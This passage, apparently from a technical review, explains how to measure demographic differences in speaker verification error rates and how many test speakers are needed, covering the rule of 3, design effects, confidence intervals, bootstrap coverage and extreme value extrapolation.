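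Estevez and Ferrer tested 12 systems, one for each combination of two networks, three methods of turning embeddings into scores, and two ways of training those methods (with and without balancing by nationality). Their main measure, a form of the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), penalises a system for giving high scores to impostors or low scores to genuine speakers. They calculated it once on the original scores and once after the best simple rescaling for each accent. The rescaled result measures discrimination, and the difference between the two results measures calibration error.

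The unbalanced systems were much worse calibrated for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents than for American and British ones. Impostor scores for these accents were too high, so impostors passed too often. One of the unbalanced systems had an FAR of 8.6% for Indian speakers, about ten times the American rate at the same threshold. Discrimination varied much less, and the confidence intervals for the accents overlapped completely. Estevez and Ferrer suspect that most of the remaining differences in discrimination came from the particular people in each group and would disappear in a larger sample.

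Rarity in the training data only partly explains the differences between accents. German and Canadian speakers were also rare, yet their results were close to those of Americans and Britons, possibly because the accents have many sounds in common. Australians did well with one network and badly with the other. Balancing the training data by nationality removed most of the calibration error without worsening results for the larger groups. However, when the team balanced the other nationalities but left out Indian speakers, results for Indian accents were no better than before balancing.

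The study's results are probably somewhat too good because both networks were trained on speech from the test speakers, and the study contains no information about women. However, the problem of impostors with a shared accent also appears outside VoxCeleb, as in Wang, Wang and Gales's study of English exams.

For speakers of English as a second language, Kamel and colleagues report EERs, averaged over their 12 networks, from 15.9% for native speakers of Arabic to 18.2% for native speakers of Hindi, with Spanish, Korean, Vietnamese and Mandarin in between. The EER for the comparison group of presumed native English speakers is 11.0%, but those recordings come from a different collection, with different microphones, rooms and sentences, so the gap does not isolate the effect of accent.

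Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by race, with 75 speakers in each of four groups (White, Black, Asian and Latino). They used a held vowel partly to reduce the influence of accent. The two best open models were most accurate for White speakers (97% in both) and least accurate for Latino speakers (88% and 85%). Black and Asian speakers ranked second and third, in a different order in each model. Azure was also most accurate for White speakers (78%), but it was least accurate for Asian speakers (61%). Each racial group had 62 men and only 13 women, so these results are mainly about men.

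### How much of the evidence comes from VoxCeleb

The audit, Jin and colleagues' experiment, the 2024 analysis, the accent study and Jain and Wang's comparison of men and women all tested VoxCeleb speakers, so any peculiarity of these celebrities or their recordings could affect all five. Where the studies agree, they provide weaker evidence than if each had tested different people.

VoxCeleb1's creators chose famous people and used face recognition software to find clips of them speaking. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding point out that this excluded anyone whose face the software failed to recognise. Most of the speakers are between 20 and 50. Hutiri and colleagues note that between 8% and 17% of the genuine pairs on the hard list, depending on nationality, consist of two clips from the same original recording. Such pairs are very easy to match, so nationalities with more of them will appear to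 have a lower FRR. The creators have since withdrawn the collection, and Hutiri and colleagues advise against using it for evaluation because of ethical and privacy concerns.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites a review of 66 open speech collections, which found that more than a third lacked information about speakers' gender and none mentioned non-binary speakers. Researchers cannot calculate a group's error rate without a record of which speakers belong to it.

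Newer benchmarks use more varied speech. For *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) assembled 26 sets of trials from 11 types of situation, with 9.15 million comparisons, and ran 18 publicly available networks on them. They argue that the very low error rates on standard tests do not fully describe how a system will perform elsewhere. By the same reasoning, gaps between groups may change with the situation. Like InterBias-SV, the benchmark tests published networks, not the commercial products that banks buy.

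### Why equal EERs can hide a gap

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same recordings if they use different measures. Most studies of group differences compare EERs, which are calculated at a threshold set separately for each group.

The made-up scores in the first section show what can go wrong. Call those speakers group A, and suppose that every score in group B, genuine or impostor, is exactly 0.10 higher. Group A's EER is 10%, at a threshold of 0.55. Group B's EER is also 10%, at a threshold of 0.65. If the operator sets a shared threshold of 0.61, the results are no longer equal:

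| Group | EER | FRR at 0.61 | FAR at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Comparing EERs would show no difference between the groups, even though strangers can get into group B's accounts and not group A's. The Indian and American speakers in Estevez and Ferrer's study are a real example of this kind of shift. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding's audit measured costs at a shared threshold, while Jin and colleagues compared EERs, so their results could differ even for the same network. But the audit also plotted error rates across all thresholds, and women did worse there too, so the choice of threshold is only part of the explanation.

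Hutiri and colleagues kept the network and recordings the same to test how the choice of measure affects the results. Indian men did 12% better than average by EER but 57% worse than average by minimum detection cost. German women had 3.8 times the EER of Australian women but only 1.7 times the minimum detection cost.

A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other because the two depend on different parts of the score range. The EER is measured at a fairly lenient threshold, where a few per cent of impostors are accepted. The detection cost normally weights false acceptances most heavily, so its minimum lies at a stricter threshold, where only impostors whose voices are very similar to the target's are accepted. A few very similar pairs of voices among the Indian men would hardly affect their EER but could greatly raise their detection cost.

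### Differences and ratios

Researchers also have to choose how to express a gap. The two usual ways are:

- Difference = group's error rate − reference error rate
- Ratio = group's error rate ÷ reference error rate

A group's error rate can be compared with the overall rate, the average of the groups or the rate of the best group. Hutiri and colleagues show how much the choice matters at a strict threshold, where the average false acceptance rate (FAR) was 0.1% and the FAR for Indian men was 0.5%. The second row of the table adds an invented false rejection rate (FRR) with the same difference of 0.4 percentage points.

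| Error | Average | Group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 percentage points | 5 |
| FRR | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.4 percentage points | 1.04 |

The difference is 0.4 points in both rows. It is trivial for the FRR, but for the FAR it means five times as many false acceptances. Hutiri and colleagues imagine an attacker who has someone else's device and tries to get in once a minute. At a FAR of 0.1%, the attacker would need an average of 1,000 attempts, or about 17 hours. At 0.5%, the average falls to 200 attempts, or less than three and a half hours. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In reality, an attacker's voice may resemble the owner's closely or hardly at all, so some attackers would succeed almost at once and others never. The average risk per attempt is still five times as high at a FAR of 0.5% as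 at 0.1%.

The same problem affects scores that summarise fairness in a single number. A common one, the fairness discrepancy rate, subtracts a weighted average of the largest differences in FAR and FRR from 1:

fairness = 1 − [α × largest FAR difference + (1 − α) × largest FRR difference]

A score of 1 means that all groups have equal error rates, and α sets the weight given to the FAR. Hutiri and colleagues set α to 1 in the strict case above because security was the concern. The system scored about 0.99, which implies that it is fair. A second score, which they calculated from ratios, implies that it is unfair. They took the logarithm of the ratio of each group's FAR to the average, ignored the sign, and averaged over the groups. On this score 0 means equality, and the system scored about 0.65, which corresponds to a typical group's FAR being nearly twice or about half the average.

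Estevez and Ferrer's results include a similar case. After balanced training, their best systems had a fairness discrepancy rate of about 0.99, but one of them had a false acceptance rate of 0.51% for Indian speakers, almost twice the 0.26% for Americans.

Hutiri and colleagues therefore recommend ratios, especially when error rates are low. But ratios become erratic when the reference is close to zero. To see how much noise widened the gap between men and women, Kamel and colleagues divided each network's gap in noise by its gap in clean speech. For one network the clean gap was 0.04 percentage points, and the ratios ran from −158 to +194. These are ratios of gaps, not of error rates, but a tiny denominator causes the same problem in both, and Kamel's team prefers to report absolute gaps. If the reference group has no errors, a ratio of error rates is undefined. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*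 describes a comparison of three fairness scores for speaker verification. Only one, a measure adapted from the Gini index of inequality, met all the criteria, which included working when a group has no errors.

Small studies often have this problem. In the 20-person example, the FRR is 10% for women and 0% for men. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is undefined. If the system had refused one attempt by a man, the men's FRR would have been 1 in 160, or about 0.6%, and the ratio would have been 16.

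## How many people an overall error rate needs

The system in the 20-person example accepted none of its 3,800 impostor trials, but this doesn't show that its FAR is zero. With enough new voices, some impostor would presumably get through. Testers can estimate how high the true rate could be without making zero acceptances surprising. That limit depends on the number of trials and, even more, on how many different people supplied them.

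### The rule of 3

Suppose a system's true error rate is *p* and testers run *N* independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Each trial avoids an error with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A system with a 1% error rate would therefore complete 300 trials without an error about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

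The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which a clean result has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of 3. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, considers the approximation satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. With only 10 trials, the Rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

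A developer who wants to show that an error rate is at most 0.1% needs at least 3,000 independent trials, and with only 3,000 the system must make no errors. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of doing so. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%, so even a system with a tenth of the claimed error rate would fail the test about one time in four.

### The rule of 30

When a test finds errors, the developer usually wants an estimate of the error rate as well as an upper bound. If errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors from test to test is roughly the square root of the average. With an average of 30 errors, the standard deviation is about 5.5, or 18% of that average. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or about 30%. So if a test finds 30 errors, the true rate is within about 30% of the estimate, with 90%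 confidence. Mansfield and Wayman, who credit this rule of 30 to the speech researcher George Doddington, give the example of 30 errors in 3,000 independent genuine trials, where the estimate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

| Error rate | Independent trials, rule of 3 (no errors) | Independent trials, rule of 30 (30 errors expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
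| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Higher confidence or a narrower margin requires more errors. Iyer calculates that 95% confidence in the same 30% margin takes about 50 errors, and 90% confidence in a 10% margin takes about 276. He also warns testers that the rule does not mean continuing until the thirtieth error, because they would not know in advance how large the test will be. They should choose the size beforehand by dividing 30 by the error rate they expect.

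Neither rule covers a test with only a few errors, such as the four false rejections in the 20-person example. Such a result needs a confidence interval calculated from the actual number of errors.

### Why more recordings do not replace more people

Both rules assume independent trials, but one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, a poor enrolment recording can cause errors every time its owner calls. Doddington and colleagues studied such differences between people in NIST's 1998 speaker recognition evaluation. They called people whom a system often fails to recognise "goats", and the woman who had all four refusals in the 20-person example may be one. "Lambs" are people whom others can easily pass as, and "wolves" are people who easily pass as others.

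Mansfield and Wayman express the effect of such differences on the uncertainty of the FRR as a sum of two parts. If *n* people each make *m* attempts, then:

variance of the measured FRR = σ²/*n* + [*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²]/(*nm*)

Here *p* is the true FRR averaged over everyone, and σ² is the variance of the FRR from person to person. Extra attempts reduce only the second part. The first part falls only when testers recruit more people, so it limits how precise an estimate from a small group can be.

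The same formula is easier to use after a change of notation. Let *r* be σ² divided by *p*(1 − *p*). This is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. It is 0 if everyone has the same FRR, and 1 if the system always accepts some people and always refuses the rest. The variance then equals the variance for *nm* independent attempts, multiplied by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

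effective sample size = *nm* ÷ design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information as the actual attempts. In the 20-person example, *m* is 10. With an assumed *r* of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size for the 200 attempts is 200 ÷ 3.7, or about 54.

To turn an effective sample size *N* into a range for the FRR, testers can use the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the measured rate *f*:

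[*f* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*N*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. Unlike the simpler "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", the Wilson interval never goes below zero, and it remains usable when errors are few. For the measured FRR of 2%, the assumed correlation makes a large difference:

| Assumed correlation *r* | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the FRR |
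|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 0.6% to 6.8% |
| 0.3 | 54 | 0.4% to 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% to 19% |

If the attempts were independent, the claim of "98% acceptance" would be compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 95%. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, the true rate could be as low as 90%.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but the example's own results point to a similar figure. Mansfield and Wayman give a way to estimate the variance from each person's count of errors:

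estimated variance = [(sum of squared error counts)/(*nm*²) − *f*²] ÷ (*n* − 1)

One woman has four errors and everyone else has none, so the sum of squares is 16. The formula gives (16/2,000 − 0.0004) ÷ 19 = 0.0004, which implies an effective sample size of 49 and a correlation of about 0.34. This estimate is unreliable because it depends entirely on one person. If the same four errors had come from four different people, the formula would have given no sign of correlation.

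Each additional attempt from the same people adds less to the effective sample size. With *r* at 0.3, increasing the attempts per person in the example from 10 to 100 would raise it only from 54 to 65, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67 (20 ÷ 0.3). Doubling the number of people to 40, with 10 attempts each, would raise it to 108.

Repeated attempts by the same people can still add useful information. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take about the same effort. In the first, 240 people each make one attempt. In the second, 200 people each make three attempts on each of two later occasions, for a total of 1,200. With a correlation of 0.3, the second test has a design effect of 2.5 and an effective sample size of 480, twice that of the first. The first would be better only if the correlation were above 0.8. They advise recruiting as many people as is practical, then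 collecting enough attempts to satisfy the rule of 3 or the rule of 30. They also recommend spreading the attempts over different days where possible, which makes each person's results less alike.

### Why impostor pairs are not independent either

Full cross-comparison produces many more impostor trials, but they reuse the same few voices. Wu and Kacker (2024), in *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence*, describe the resulting dependence among the scores as ubiquitous in speaker recognition tests, since testers with limited resources reuse the same people to obtain more scores.

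The 3,800 impostor trials in the 20-person example come from 190 pairs of people, with 20 trials per pair. If two people sound alike, many of their 20 trials may go wrong together. Pairs can also be related to one another. A woman whose voice is easy to match may cause false acceptances in several of the 19 pairs that include her. Only pairs with nobody in common are fully independent, and 20 people can form just 10 of those at a time. The upper bound on the FAR depends on which of these a tester counts as one observation:

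| What counts as one observation | Number | 95% upper bound on the FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 3,800 | 0.08% |
| Every pair of people | 190 | 1.6% |
| Only pairs that share no person | 10 | 26% |

The three bounds on the FAR differ because they make different assumptions about the same data. The first assumes that the 20 trials within a pair are independent, which is hard to believe. The second assumes that those trials are perfectly correlated but that pairs with a person in common are independent. The third is very cautious because it treats the other 180 pairs as if they added no information.

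The truth lies between these extremes. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula for the variance of the FAR that shows what decides the matter. For *G* people, it implies:

effective number of pairs = [*G*(*G* − 1)/2] ÷ [1 + 2(*G* − 2)*c*]

Here *c* is the correlation between the results of two pairs that share a person. With 20 people the formula becomes 190 ÷ (1 + 36*c*). If *c* is zero, all 190 pairs count. A correlation of 0.05 cuts the effective number to 68, because each pair shares a person with 36 others. The correlation cannot exceed 0.5, since two such pairs share only one of their two members. At 0.5 the effective number is 190 ÷ 19, which is 10. The bound of 26% therefore describes the worst case, in which the separate effects of the two individuals fully explain each pair's result.

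In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, this correlation mattered more as the FAR rose. At the very low FARs that developers hope for, the effective number of pairs may therefore be well above the minimum. But researchers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no false acceptances, so they cannot show that a number above the minimum is right.

The estimate of the FAR may be biased if some pairs of speakers have far more trials than others, according to *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019), which treats the FAR as an average over pairs, each with its own false acceptance rate. The 20-person example avoids this problem because each pair supplies 20 trials.

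### From trials to people

The table below uses the same reasoning to show the smallest group that could support each error rate. It relies on the rule of 3, so it applies only if the test finds no errors. The FRR figures assume 10 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.3.

| Error rate to support | People for the FRR | People for the FAR, if every pair counts | People for the FAR, if only pairs sharing no person count |
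|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 12 | 120 |
| 1% | 111 | 25 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 1,110 | 78 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 11,100 | 246 | 60,000 |

Testers thus need more than a hundred people to support a claim of a 1% FRR, even if the system makes no mistakes. To estimate a rate of about 1% by the rule of 30, they would need ten times as many. The correlation will differ between systems, and the number of people needed to test the FRR would change with it.

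The two FAR columns differ widely, and published advice does not always make clear which assumption it uses. A standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), considers a false match rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million. By the rule of 30, measuring that rate takes 30 million comparisons, which the standard equates with several thousand people. About 7,700 people form 30 million pairs, so the advice makes sense if every pair counts as independent. If only pairs with nobody in common counted, the test would need 60 million people.

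These numbers help only if the test group represents the people the claim covers. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, distinguish uncertainty from error and list unrepresentative samples as a source of uncertainty. A confidence interval normally covers only random differences between samples from the same population. If a test of 1,110 people under 32 produces no errors, it supports an FRR of 0.1% only for people under 32. Mansfield and Wayman point out that as a test grows, bias in the choice of volunteers or surroundings eventually outweighs random error, and recruiting more people in the same way then brings little benefit.

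### Which interval methods work on small tests

Several popular methods of calculating the interval from dependent trials give intervals that are too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues compared six methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true error rates. Each simulated test had 50 people with five samples each, giving 500 genuine comparisons and about 31,000 impostor comparisons. Each sample was a list of 128 numbers that combined a part specific to the person with a random part that changed from sample to sample. They generated up to 1,000 such tests and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate, which should happen about 95% of the time if the method is sound.

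Four of the methods are forms of the bootstrap, which creates many imitation data sets by drawing at random from the real one, recalculates the error rate for each one, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The four differ in what they draw from the real data.

| Method | How it works | Result for the FAR | Result for the FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Counts every comparison as independent | Too narrow, and worse at higher FARs | Too narrow at 1% and 10% |
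| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people, and keeps every comparison that involves them | Too narrow | Far too narrow at 0.1% |
| Two-level bootstrap | Draws people, then draws again from their comparisons | Too narrow | Slightly too wide at higher rates, far too narrow at 0.1% |
| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people, and keeps only comparisons among those drawn | Good at 1%, too wide to be useful at 0.1% | Far too narrow at 0.1% |
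| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person a random weight of 0 or 2 | Good at 1%, too wide to be useful at 0.1% | Far too narrow at 0.1% |
| Adjusted Wilson | Uses an effective sample size | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |

The subsets bootstrap fails for the FAR because it reproduces only part of the dependence between comparisons. When it draws a person, it includes that person's comparisons with everyone else, including people it has not drawn. The resampled data sets therefore vary less than real tests with new people would. The vertex bootstrap avoids this by drawing both members of each pair, but it exaggerates the variation between individual pairs when false acceptances are rare.

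All four bootstraps work poorly when errors are so rare that many tests contain none. With an FRR of 0.1%, 500 genuine comparisons produce an average of half an error. If the original test has no errors, every imitation data set has none either, and the bootstrap returns an interval from 0% to 0%. The same would happen with the FAR in the 20-person example.

For the example's FRR, a bootstrap that draws 20 people at random, allowing repeats, omits the one woman with errors 36% of the time and draws her more than three times in fewer than 2% of cases. The bootstrap's 95% interval is 0% to 6%, compared with 0.4% to 10% for the Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 54. The bootstrap's upper limit is much too low for a test in which one person had all the errors.

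The naive Wilson interval's coverage of the FAR became worse when Fogliato and colleagues increased the number of people from 5 to 100. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people, so the naive interval shrinks faster than the real uncertainty. In another demonstration, they compared two algorithms with the same true FAR of 10%. The naive Wilson interval, the subsets bootstrap and the two-level bootstrap could each have led a tester to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse.

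Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval with an adjusted effective sample size. This size is *f*(1 − *f*) divided by the variance, which they estimate from the data, taking account of shared people. They set its minimum at the number of people for the FRR and half that number for the FAR. In the 20-person example, the effective sample size for the FRR is about 52, and the interval is 0.4% to 10%, almost the same as with an assumed correlation of 0.3. For the FAR, there are no errors from which to estimate a variance, so the effective sample size is the minimum, 10, and the interval is 0% to 28%. The upper limit is close to the 26% from the most cautious count of pairs, and differs slightly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and approximate.

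The recommendation has some support from real data. The same team drew groups of 50 people from a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 individuals and applied a face recognition network. The adjusted Wilson interval again did better than the bootstraps when error rates were close to zero. At an FRR of 1%, however, all the methods they tried on the photographs gave intervals that were too narrow, possibly because photographs taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so that even different people's results are related. Voice tests can have the same problem if everyone uses one room or one telephone line. The simulations used artificial embeddings and the photographs were of faces, so a test on voices would be useful, although the mathematics of comparisons that share a person is the same for faces and voices.

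For speaker recognition tests, Wu and Kacker use a two-layer bootstrap to estimate the standard error of a detection cost averaged over two thresholds. The two-level bootstrap that failed in the simulations used a different procedure and measure, so its failure does not prove that theirs fails. But it is a good reason to check the coverage of any such method before applying it to a small group.

### How the choice of recordings affects the result

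Even with a fixed group of speakers, testers must decide which recordings to compare. In their 2022 dataset guidelines, Hutiri and colleagues grade pairs of recordings as trivial, easy, medium or hard. A genuine pair, meaning two clips of the same person, is trivial if both clips come from the same original recording and medium if they come from different ones. Impostor pairs range from trivial, when the speakers differ in both sex and nationality, to hard, when they share both.

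Hutiri and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf network on the "hard" VoxCeleb1 list and on a list they built themselves, which covered speakers of eight nationalities. The new list had 520 genuine and 520 impostor pairs for every speaker and no trivial genuine pairs. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the false rejection rate was 5% on the old list and 15% on the new one.

They attribute the tripling of the FRR to the harder genuine pairs, but removing trivial pairs cannot account for much of it. Such pairs made up at most 17% of any nationality's genuine pairs on the old list. Even if the system had accepted all of them, leaving them out at the same threshold would have raised the FRR only from 5% to about 6%. The system did not change, so the increase came from the test, but its exact cause is unclear. The new list also has different impostor pairs, which may have required a higher threshold,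 and it gives every speaker equal weight.

Chance also affects the results, as the 30% swing from random pairing among the 54 Canadians showed. The team repeated the experiment with Indian and British speakers, and with up to 520 impostor pairs per speaker instead of 50. The results varied most for the 26 Indians and least for the 215 Britons, and they varied less as the number of pairs grew. The variation remained largest at very low FARs and very low FRRs, where the result depends on only a few pairs.

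Hutiri and colleagues derive six guidelines for a test list from these experiments. Each speaker should have the same number of pairs, at least 500 impostor pairs, and as many genuine pairs as impostor pairs. The pairs should be realistically difficult, with the same proportion of pairs at each level of difficulty. Testers should also repeat the evaluation with different random pairings to see whether the result is stable.

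The guidelines do not set a minimum number of speakers, a question the team did not study in detail and left for future research. This matters for small tests because 20 people who each supplied 33 recordings could meet the target of 500. One person's 33 recordings form 528 genuine pairs, and many more impostor pairs when matched with the other people's recordings. Five random versions of the list might agree closely because they would all contain the same 20 voices. That agreement would show that the choice of recordings hardly matters, but not how the results would change with 20 other people.

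### Extrapolating from the highest impostor scores

Defenders of small tests can fairly object that counting errors wastes information. Suppose two systems each accept none of 3,800 impostor attempts at a threshold of 0.70, but the highest impostor score is 0.69 in the first system and 0.45 in the second. The rule of 3 gives both the same upper bound on the error rate, even though the second system has a wider margin below the threshold.

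The 2024 ISO/IEC standard describes a way to use this information. It relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the chance of wind speeds or tsunami heights beyond any on record. Testers fit a curve to the highest impostor scores and extend it past the threshold to estimate a false match rate, even if they have seen no false matches. The method covers single comparisons, and the standard expressly excludes the FAR for complete login attempts.

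The standard offers two models. In the first, testers divide the impostor scores into blocks, take the highest few from each block (typically one to five), and fit a generalised extreme value distribution to them. In the second, they choose a cut-off *u* and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to all the scores above it. The estimated rate at a threshold *t* is then:

false match rate = share of scores above *u* × [1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

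The scale σ, which is unrelated to the σ² in the formula for the FRR, describes how quickly high scores become rare just above the cut-off. The shape ξ describes how they decline further out. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(*t* − *u*)/σ), which is an exponential decline. A negative ξ means that scores have a maximum, and a positive ξ means that very high scores are more common than under an exponential decline.

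Suppose that 4% of the impostor scores in the 20-person example, or 152 of 3,800, are above 0.40, that σ is 0.05 and that the threshold is 0.70. If ξ is zero, the estimated false match rate is 0.04 × e^(−6), or about 0.01%. Under the rule of 3, supporting a rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons would require 30,000 independent trials. The method's main attraction is that it needs less data, which makes it a sensible choice for developers who cannot recruit thousands of people. Yamada and Matsunami (2021) applied the generalised Pareto model to face, gait and voice comparisons to reduce the cost of collecting data.

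The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With a ξ of −0.1, the estimate in the illustration falls to 0.0004%, and with 0.1 it rises to 0.04%, almost 90 times as high. All three values are compatible with a test that finds no false matches. The standard therefore requires testers to report a confidence interval. It also calls for them to plot the observed scores against the fitted distribution and to choose a cut-off in a range where the estimated shape stays stable. These checks can reveal a bad fit to the observed scores, but they cannot directly test the curve beyond the highest score.

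In their 2002 guidance, Mansfield and Wayman say that testers must take the observed scores as they are and must not replace them with a model "under any circumstances". A case from forensic science supports their caution, because it shows how an apparently reasonable model can fail at high scores, which matter most. FRStat, a program for fingerprint examiners, fits a mixture of logistic curves to similarity scores. According to *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), the fitted curve falls too quickly at high scores, so the program significantly understates the risk of a false identification. Extreme value models are less prone to this fault, because testers fit them to the highest scores alone and have theoretical grounds for the choice of curve.

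Reusing voices is a problem here too, because each pair of people supplies 20 trials. The 152 high scores in the illustration might come from only eight pairs of similar-sounding people, so treating the scores as 152 independent observations would give much too narrow an interval.

*Extrapolating false alarm rates in automatic speaker verification* (2020) estimates false alarm rates for larger numbers of impostors. It considers an attacker who searches a set of speakers for the voice closest to the target's. The larger the set, the closer the best match will be. If each of 1,000 speakers independently had a 0.1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A test with 20 people offers only 19 possible impostors for each target, so it cannot measure this risk directly, but a model of how scores vary between pairs of speakers can estimate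 it.

All these methods assume that the new voices will resemble the ones in the test. Close relatives, for example, can produce a separate cluster of high scores. ISO/IEC considers the extrapolation method suitable for data that include such relatives, but a curve fitted to unrelated people's scores doesn't account for that cluster. If groups of people differ significantly and are too large to ignore, the standard allows testers to split the data and extrapolate for each group separately. It also requires them to describe the people who took part. In the 20-person example, the pairs of women supply only 120 impostor scores, and about five of these would be above the cut-off if women's scores followed the overall pattern. That is far too few to fit a curve, and there are no scores for customers over 32.

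## How many people each group needs

A test can have enough people overall and still have too few in one group. In the 20-person example, any figure for women rests on four voices, however well the system worked for the sixteen men. How many people a group needs depends on what the testers want to show:

- To estimate a group's error rate, they need a confidence interval narrow enough to be useful.
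- To show that the rate lies below a limit, they need only an upper confidence bound under that limit. Some certification rules, including the FIDO Alliance's, set limits of this kind for groups.
- To show that two groups differ, they need a gap larger than chance would plausibly produce between two samples of that size.

### The 20-person example, counted by person

The system refused women in 4 of 40 attempts, but all four refusals came from one woman, so counting people is safer than counting attempts. One of the four women had trouble with the system, and none of the sixteen men did.

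| Group | People with trouble | Exact 95% interval for the share with trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.6% to 81% |
| Men | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0% to 21% |

An exact interval excludes a possible true share only if that share would produce a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. The women's interval is so wide that the study's result is consistent both with a system that causes problems for almost no women and with one that causes problems for most of them.

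Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare two small groups. It calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if sex made no difference. Only one of the 20 participants had trouble, and the chance that this person would be one of the 4 women is 4/20. The p-value is therefore 0.2, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Treating the 200 attempts as independent would give a very different answer. If four refusals were scattered at random, the chance that all of them would fall among the women's 40 attempts is about 0.001. That looks like strong evidence against the system, but one woman had all four refusals, so the calculation counts her difficulty four times.

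The false acceptance rate (FAR) is even harder to pin down for a small group, because it has so few pairs. The system made no false acceptances, so only upper bounds are available:

| Pairs | Number | 95% upper bound on the FAR | Pairs that share no person | 95% upper bound on the FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 120 | 2.5% | 8 | 31% |
| Two women | 6 | 39% | 2 | 78% |
| One man, one woman | 64 | 4.6% | 4 | 53% |

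Even if all six female pairs were independent, a system that wrongly accepts 39% of female pairs would have a 5% chance of accepting none of these six.

A sample of four women may also leave out whole types of voice. If the system fails for a type that 5% of women have, such as a particular accent, four randomly chosen women have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of including at least one woman with it. Testers would need 59 women to raise that chance to 95%, and one woman would still be too few to estimate an error rate for that type.

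### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose the imaginary study also found "no significant difference between women and men". Fisher's test supports that statement, but this does not show that the system works equally well for both. When no men have trouble, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least two of the four women do.

If a fifth of all women have trouble with the system and no men do, four randomly chosen women would include two or more with trouble only 18% of the time. This figure is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. The study would miss this large difference 82% of the time, and 41% of the time it would include no women who had trouble.

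A smaller study is more likely to find "no significant difference". *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical studies, points out that removing participants has this effect without making the groups any more equal. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that, in tests of algorithmic fairness, the same artificial gap was detected in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with no detected gap as unresolved, not as fairly treated.

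A conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis that two groups are equal, but not for it, a point Halsey (2025) makes to biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends equivalence testing, which asks whether any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, testers choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

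*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) applies this method to a detector rather than a speaker verification system. It requires the difference in accuracy between men and women, or between people under and over 40, to lie within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence. This standard is demanding enough that when the researchers split a subset at random into halves of 1,280 samples, which should differ only by chance, the confidence interval could extend beyond the 2-point margin.

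The 20-person example would fail any such test. The share of people with trouble is 25 percentage points higher among women than among men, with an approximate 95% interval of −3 to +70 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for women to a large disadvantage, so they establish neither equality nor a difference.

### Planning a comparison

Testers can calculate the necessary group size before they recruit anyone. They first decide how large a gap they want to be able to detect. If the two groups' false rejection rates (FRRs) are *a* and *b*, with average *q*, the number of independent attempts each group needs is approximately:

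*n* = [1.96 × √(2*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

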